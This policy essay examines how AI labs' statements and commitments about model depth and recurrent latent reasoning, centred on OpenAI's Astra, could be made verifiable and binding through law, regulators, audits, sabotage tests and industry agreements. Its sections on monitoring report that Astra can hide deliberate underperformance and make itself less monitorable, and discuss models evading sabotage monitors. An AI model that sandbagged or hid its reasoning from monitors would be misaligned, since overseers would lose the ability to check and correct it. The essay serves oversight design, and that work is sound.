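The main anti-fraud rule in securities law covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. A lab's statement breaks the rule only if it is false or misleading about something important to investors and the speaker knew this or was reckless. Investors might well care if a hidden design exposed a company to regulation or lawsuits. But in a federal class action, they must explain in their complaint why the statement was misleading, and they usually can't demand internal documents until a judge has allowed the case to go ahead. They would need evidence about the secret design before they could use the court to obtain it. The attorney general and the FTC are better placed because they can demand documents before suing.

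All these routes become much harder when the claim is vague. For example, the hypothetical 60-layer model that runs its loop four times and has a shared cache is about 1.3 times as deep as the assumed GPT-4 for one token, but over 600 times as deep over a thousand-token answer. A lab could say that this model was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and find respected experts to testify that depth normally means depth per token.

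A prosecutor could still argue that the claim was misleading, because a literally true statement can leave out the most important fact. But the court would have to decide what readers understood by "depth", and Pachocki's readers weren't sure. A claim as precise as the one in the audit plan would be either true or false, apart from small disagreements about counting.

Penalties for false statements give a cautious lab a reason to be vague or say nothing. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that under the law, companies might find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. Such penalties work best when labs also have a duty to make the statements, and no American law requires statements about architecture.

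California sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming inadequate safeguards for the attack on Hugging Face and calling the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The state has to show that OpenAI is legally responsible for the harm, but not that the company lied about its model's design. If the case succeeds, labs will have a stronger financial reason to keep their models easy to monitor. But a court can impose this kind of liability only after something has gone wrong.

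### Should the public rely on a regulator's word?

A regulator could examine a secret design and tell the public only its conclusion. For example, the AI Office might announce that on a certain date none of OpenAI's near-frontier models was more than 5.6 times as deep as gpt-oss-120b.

The best argument for having a regulator ask about depth is that it can make the question precise. It can define depth, ask for the maximum over a model's whole response, and set a deadline for the reply. OpenAI would face a large fine if its reply was misleading. The AI Office could put the same question to Anthropic and Google, so the companies couldn't each choose the definition that suited them. A private auditor can propose the same terms, but a lab that refuses them risks only bad publicity.

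It would also partly answer Achiam's objection that publishing technical methods helps competitors, because the regulator would not publish them. The security objection is harder to answer. The Decoder reported that when the Commission was discussing access to powerful models in May, journalists asked how it would keep them safe, and its spokesperson gave no specifics. To answer a question about depth, evaluators could at least work on the lab's premises, as private reviewers might.

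#### Expertise

Regulators also face a shortage of qualified reviewers. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030.

Hiring outside experts would help, but the Commission has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible and doesn't automatically exclude anyone, but it could complicate appointing people who have recently reviewed a lab's systems, who are among the best qualified.

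#### Speed

OpenAI released Astra's successor about two months after Astra. To inspect Astra in that time, the AI Office would have had to read the Model Report, ask for the detailed architecture, decide that the answer was insufficient, consult the board, and arrange access. Before imposing a fine, it would also have to give OpenAI at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

In an emergency, the Commission can act faster and even keep a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A model's great depth alone wouldn't be enough, because the Act sets no maximum depth. The AI Office could save time by asking every signatory for its depth figures now, before any dispute, and requesting new ones with each Model Report.

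#### Secrecy

A regulator's findings don't reassure outsiders if they stay private. Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to publish the results of an evaluation, and the Commission must protect business secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as an obstacle to enforcing the Act. OpenAI could claim that even a ratio is secret, but that claim seems weak because Pachocki has already published a rough ratio.

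If the AI Office says nothing about Astra, outsiders can't tell whether it checked the model's depth and was satisfied, found a problem and is negotiating, or never asked. Even a public statement that OpenAI "complies with the Act" wouldn't help, because a model of any depth could comply. The AI Office would need to publish the ratio and the basis for it, as a private reviewer would. Critics could then argue about whether the figure was too high, but they would still have to trust the officials who calculated it.

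## What would make a stated limit binding?

A regulator can ask how deep a model is, but no law in the EU or the US sets a maximum. OpenAI could double the number of loops in its next model without breaking any public promise. How long a limit lasts therefore depends on whether the lab has committed to it or has only made an engineering choice.

### Commitments and engineering choices

An engineering choice determines what a lab has built, and a commitment restricts what it may build later. Outsiders can recognise a commitment by six features:

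- a term precise enough that two people measuring the same model would agree on the result
- a list or definition of the models it covers, including unreleased ones
- a duration
- a public procedure for changing it
- a way for someone outside the lab to detect a breach
- a cost if the lab breaks it

OpenAI has made two statements that people could mistake for a limit on latent computation. One is Pachocki's post about Astra's depth, and the other is the promise in Astra's system card not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit". Neither has many of these features:

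| Feature | Pachocki's post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Precise term | Partly: a ratio, but no definition of depth | No: the limit has no number |
| Models covered | Partly: Astra and other "present frontier models" | No: presumably later models, but it doesn't say which |
| Duration | No | No |
| Procedure for changes | No | No: the card has a public change log, but no rule for changing the promise |
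| Means of detection | No | Partly: OpenAI publishes some monitoring results |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity, and possibly legal trouble if the figure was false | Mainly bad publicity |

Pachocki's post is more precise than the card, but it isn't a promise. The card makes a promise but gives no number, and *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, an essay on the Astra dispute, argues that "a speed limit without a number isn't a limit at all." OpenAI could accept almost any decline and still say the limit was lower.

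A lab can keep to a practice for years without a formal commitment, but the practice can weaken without anyone deciding to drop it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and has tried ever since not to train on it. But he admits that the boundary has blurred as models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use.

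A binding version of Pachocki's statement might read as follows:

*Until the end of 2027, OpenAI will not train or run any near-frontier model with more than 5.6 times the NLS depth of gpt-oss-120b, measured over a whole answer at the highest available setting. OpenAI will announce any change to this limit six months before it starts training a model that needs the change. An outside reviewer will check compliance every three months and publish the result. OpenAI will stop using any model that exceeds the limit.*

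The figure of 5.6 is twice the depth assumed earlier for GPT-4. If Pachocki's ratio is a maximum and covers whole answers, Astra probably complies already, and OpenAI would have to give up only some future options.

A penalty for a breach is the hardest part to supply, because in this draft OpenAI would have to punish itself. It could put the limit in its published safety framework, which California law requires it to follow, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of its size. A contract entitling business customers to refunds if a reviewer found a breach could cost OpenAI much more.

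### Why a lab might stop at a few loops

Looping lets a developer get more performance from a model of a given size. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a comment about an experiment in which running a block of layers twice had the same effect as giving the model 1.38 times as many parameters. If that held at large scale, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

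But each loop takes computing power, as the technical primer *Looped Transformers* notes. Running every layer twice roughly doubles the arithmetic for each token, whereas adding 38% more parameters to a standard model raises it by about 38%. A lab short of memory might accept the extra computation, but a lab short of processors probably wouldn't.

The benefits of extra loops also shrink. According to the AI-written literature summary in the same analysis, accuracy in one set of small experiments rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth. At that rate, going from four loops to eight helps about as much as going from two to four, but adds twice as much arithmetic. In another set, basic looped models with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a more stable design could train with 12.

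OpenAI may therefore use few loops because more wouldn't be worth the money. But The Information reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, which would be real restraint. OpenAI could support that account by disclosing how well Astra performs with more loops. If seven loops work no better than four, OpenAI gives up no performance by stopping at four, and the limit is no evidence of what it would do if a deeper model were much better.

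The best number of loops could also rise if researchers find more stable ways to train looped models, or if memory becomes scarcer relative to processing power. The analysis's author has also argued that recurrent designs become more practical as labs put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, where a model already writes its answers one token at a time. A design that carries internal numbers from token to token therefore gives up less of the speed of parallel training there.

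Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned about this kind of later scaling. He said that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it would have the option to increase recurrence massively and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Greenblatt, who had asked about the "dial", feared the same. A low figure for Astra today doesn't address their concern, which was about what the design makes easy to do next.

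Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he would love frontier labs to jointly commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale. His colleague Carroll thought everyone should have an interest in shared bounds on monitorability. Another colleague, Achiam, disagreed because he considers the chain of thought too brittle a technique to coordinate the industry around. None of them was speaking for OpenAI, but Korbak's and Carroll's posts suggest that a commitment would have some support inside the company.

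### Restricting the design

In an architecture-based commitment, a lab promises not to build certain designs, which it can define by a numerical limit or by a category. According to *categorical taboos*, most technical experts prefer a numerical limit because total depth matters more for monitoring than whether the depth comes from loops.

The essay's author prefers a categorical ban on any recurrence that doesn't pass through natural language, and compares it to the taboo on nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear weapons are weaker than the largest conventional bombs, but countries treat all nuclear weapons as forbidden because there would be no obvious place to stop if they allowed small ones. The author also thinks companies would accept a limit on layers mainly because adding layers is hard anyway.

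Nobody has agreed on a number for the limit, and the evidence for choosing one is poor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. But it also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in a sabotage test.

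Doubling the depth matters a great deal if the first result is the better guide, and fairly little if the second is. The researchers aren't very confident in the first result's exact number, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. A limit set now would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, as many speed limits are, but that doesn't rule out setting one.

A ban on all recurrence would have ruled out Astra even if OpenAI could have built an equally deep model without loops, yet it would allow an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. A narrower ban seems better. Labs could agree not to build any model whose unreadable path grows in proportion to how long it works on an answer. This would forbid designs like Coconut, and looped models whose runs share a cache, but allow a fixed number of loops for each token.

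Such a rule is also fairly easy to state precisely. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion of possible agreements, pointed out that designs with unbounded depth have an exact mathematical definition. The commenter thought there was only about a 25% chance that such designs would become a problem, but that they could quickly become very dangerous if they did. A lab could add a numerical limit on depth per token to deal with ordinary looping.

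### Restricting the results

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, started that discussion by proposing an outcome-based commitment. Labs argue that current models are safe partly because the models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. Hubinger thinks latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could make this argument false, so he wants labs to test the argument directly.

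Under his proposal, a lab would use a model internally only if the model failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. Testers would first try to bring out the model's full ability, and the monitor could use any method the lab uses in practice to read the model's internal activity. He suggested starting with a joint statement from the labs or a transparency measure, and moving to a ban later.

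The proposal leaves labs free to choose their designs. A lab could build a very deep model if it could monitor the model well enough to understand it. If the monitoring failed, the lab could improve it or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. People who disagree about whether latent reasoning will be safe would have a way to prove that it is or to stop it.

The proposal would also cover declines in monitorability that have nothing to do with architecture. OpenAI says Astra's decline is of this kind. One commenter liked the proposal partly because it would also restrain ordinary scaling unless monitoring kept up.

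#### Disputes over the tests

According to the most detailed reply, Hubinger's proposal is better than no commitment, but labs would fight over every result. Testers have to decide how hard to push the model. Hubinger would begin by training it to complete the tasks without triggering the monitor, but thinks training directly against the monitor would eventually be too harsh. A model might pass after a little of this training and fail after more, and nobody has agreed on when to stop. The people deciding would have worked on the model for months and have strong incentives to use it.

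A model passes the sabotage test by failing its tasks, so one that underperforms on purpose would also pass. Because OpenAI found that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, testers have to train a model on the tasks instead of just asking it to try.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could change how monitorable it appeared. Monitors reading Astra's reasoning caught less of its cheating on programming tasks when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. But Astra seemed unable to make itself more monitorable than usual. OpenAI concluded that misaligned models might be able to mislead it about how well monitoring worked. Astra's apparent inability to improve its score is mildly reassuring, because a lab using these tests as a gate should worry most about a model that looks easier to monitor than it is.

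Sabotage tests can also check only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, while a readable chain of thought can reveal things nobody was looking for. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning and latent reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. A lab that judged monitorability only by its tests would probably overestimate it.

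#### The cost of starting again

Hubinger says that if a model fails a test, the lab can always reverse the change that caused the problem. The critic answers that reversing an architecture change means repeating the training run, which is very expensive. Labs would look for a cheaper fix, such as a little extra training to repair the chain of thought, and then argue about whether it had worked.

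A commitment based on architecture avoids most of this because a lab can calculate a model's depth before training it. If an engineer proposes running a loop 31 times and the limit is seven, the engineer can change the plan in an afternoon.

#### Evidence that arrives too late

Someone defending Hubinger's approach replied that a technique is easier to remove once there is clear evidence of harm. This is probably true, but the evidence may take several model generations to appear, because a new architecture might make little difference at first and still change how quickly silent reasoning improves.

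Suppose the no-CoT horizon of ordinary models doubles with each generation, while that of models with a new design triples:

| Generation | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 80 minutes | 270 minutes |

The high end of the outside estimate of Astra's horizon was almost three times the low end. With measurements that rough, testers couldn't be confident of a difference until the fourth generation. By then the lab would have built its training methods and perhaps its hardware around the new design, and competitors might have copied it.

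#### Using both

The critic suggested committing to both kinds of limit. An architectural rule would remove some of the largest sources of pressure on the tests and might give researchers more time to learn to read models' internal numbers. The tests would catch problems the rule missed, such as training that makes a model better at hiding its intentions.

The critic also suggested that labs commit to publishing their results instead of reaching a certain score. An outside party would confirm the methods and check the unredacted results. Labs would then have less reason to game the tests, and could include experimental ones that are too unreliable to decide whether a lab may use a model. Labs are far from doing this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, two on the quality of the reasoning and two on how well monitoring works, and finds that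 none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

Combining the two kinds of limit seems right because they fail in different ways. The architectural limit should come first because it applies before the lab has paid for training. It should allow exceptions for safer designs that nobody has invented yet, based on the kind of evidence that Redwood Research wants companies to specify in advance. A lab that wanted to exceed the depth limit could train a smaller version, show the evidence to an outside reviewer, and ask for an exception before the full training run.

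Both kinds of limit assume that monitoring works reasonably well now. Another commenter questioned this, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring had recently failed to prevent several serious incidents. A lab could keep its models at today's level of monitorability and still fail to catch a disaster.

### How earlier promises have fared

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

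The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores don't prove that the companies broke their promises, because a company might protect its weights well without publishing how, and a few barely develop models. If a lab promised a depth limit without arranging for anyone to check it, outsiders would probably know as little about it as they do about weight security.

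Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no mechanism for monitoring them. The White House also changed which models the commitments covered. In July 2023, they applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, but the version that eight more companies signed in September applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing.

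At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one. The other eight had not, although publication was the easiest part of the promise to check.

#### Frameworks that changed

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks but later loosened them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

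That is a reasonable safeguard against being the only careful company, but a similar clause in a depth limit would be risky while designs remain secret. OpenAI couldn't easily confirm how deep a competitor's model was, so a rumour like the one about Claude Mythos might convince its staff that the limit no longer made sense.

In May 2025, shortly before first applying its security rules to a new model, Anthropic narrowed them so that they no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing its model weights. In 2026 it went much further, dropping a binding commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outstripped its safety measures, according to *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. It replaced that commitment with a nonbinding framework that it expects to revise. Co-founder Jared Kaplan justified the change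 by saying that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead.

Kaplan makes a serious argument that if a careful lab pauses and a careless one doesn't, the careless lab may end up with the best model. But the same argument would apply to a depth limit as soon as keeping it put a lab at a competitive disadvantage. Anyone who relies on a lab's unilateral promise should expect the lab to reconsider it then.

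OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over Astra's risk assessments shows why the procedure for changes also matters. If OpenAI had published a clear rule about which version of its framework applied to each model, outsiders could have settled the question quickly.

#### A framework that had an effect

OpenAI's framework constrained the development of Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that the model might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

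OpenAI had written down the cyber threshold in advance, was already testing for it, and had said that crossing it would require stronger safeguards. It had also just been publicly embarrassed by the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to know how much credit the framework deserves. OpenAI has no comparable threshold for depth, so a proposal from its researchers for a model ten times as deep would not automatically trigger a similar response.

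### Could the labs bind one another?

If competition leads labs to loosen their promises, they might be more likely to keep a promise that every lab made. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It said that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to help develop ways to coordinate, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

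A simple example shows the problem. Suppose a much deeper model would win a lab $10 billion of business from its only rival, but poorer monitoring would cost it $4 billion in accidents and lost trust. The lab's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, would be:

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the limit | 0 | −10 |
| Lab breaks the limit | +6 | −4 |

The lab does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both build deeper models and each loses $4 billion. Both would prefer an agreement, but each would profit by $6 billion if it secretly broke the agreement while the other kept it.

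A penalty can change this, but only if somebody is likely to discover the breach. To outweigh the profit, the penalty has to exceed $30 billion if the chance of discovery is 20%, but only about $6.7 billion if the chance is 90%. Better verification therefore makes it possible to enforce an agreement with penalties that companies might accept.

The labs might also come to value monitoring more. If the cost of poor monitoring rose above $10 billion, each lab would keep the limit without any agreement. Carroll expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. But a company in a hurry might underestimate that cost, and other people could bear much of it.

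#### Existing forms of cooperation

The labs already cooperate on related problems. Since at least April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information about Chinese competitors that train on their models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which in January published an *Issue Brief* (2026) explaining chain-of-thought monitoring. The Forum could be a natural place to agree on a definition of depth. But a depth limit might cost members money, while sharing information about copying protects their businesses.

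OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a broader promise when they signed the White House Accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under the accord, each of the six signatories should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its safety measures, use an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

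The accord does little to bind its signatories. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The signatories have already accepted outside auditing in principle, so the accord could still be useful if they asked their external auditors to report each model's depth.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a more demanding scheme. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause some of its work, others would pause similar work, and all of them would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models. This would suit a depth agreement well, because the auditor could measure every model by the same method without showing any lab's design to the others.

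#### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to limit their products may be illegal, whatever their motives. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its October analysis, *AI Pacing Agreements*, that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, can prohibit such agreements. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Companies would also have to consider trade secrets, their duties to shareholders and the risk of private lawsuits.

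A depth limit is narrower than a general slowdown, since labs could still compete on price, data and every other aspect of design. But looping can improve a model's performance, so a court might see the limit as an agreement to make worse products. A safety motive might not make the limit legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

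Labs also lack official guidance on collaboration between competitors, because US agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one by July. Anthropic has asked for more clarity about which kinds of cooperation on safety are legal, and some lawyers have proposed that Congress create an exemption.

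Critics suspect that the labs want an exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors with compliance costs. Such suspicion is reasonable when the largest companies write rules for their own industry. But a depth limit is less open to this objection than most safety rules, because calculating a ratio from a configuration file would add little to a small developer's costs.

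Labs could reduce the legal risk by agreeing only to publish their depths. That wouldn't restrict anyone's products, and a shared auditor could collect the figures so that rivals didn't exchange technical secrets. Each lab could then announce its own limit independently. If the government set the limit instead, the labs wouldn't need to agree with one another, but the Trump administration has resisted efforts to slow AI development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists its opposition among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad.

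#### Defection

A lab could secretly break an agreement by training a deeper prototype and leaving it off the list it gave the auditor. Holland & Knight describe Amodei's plan for slowing AI development, which would begin by placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators, like the government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act, might notice a prototype that a visiting auditor would miss.

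A developer that never signed the accord could still undermine it. The signatories are all American, and a Chinese company might release a very deep model that outperformed theirs. If it published the weights, as many Chinese developers do, anyone could measure the depth immediately. The signatories would then know what performance they were giving up, and investors and the government would press them to abandon the limit.

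Labs will therefore want the right to withdraw, and probably few would sign an agreement without it. But if a lab could withdraw on the day it released a deeper model, it could spend months training the model in secret and give its rivals no warning. A lab should have to give notice before training begins, so that other labs and the public have time to object while it can still easily change its plans.
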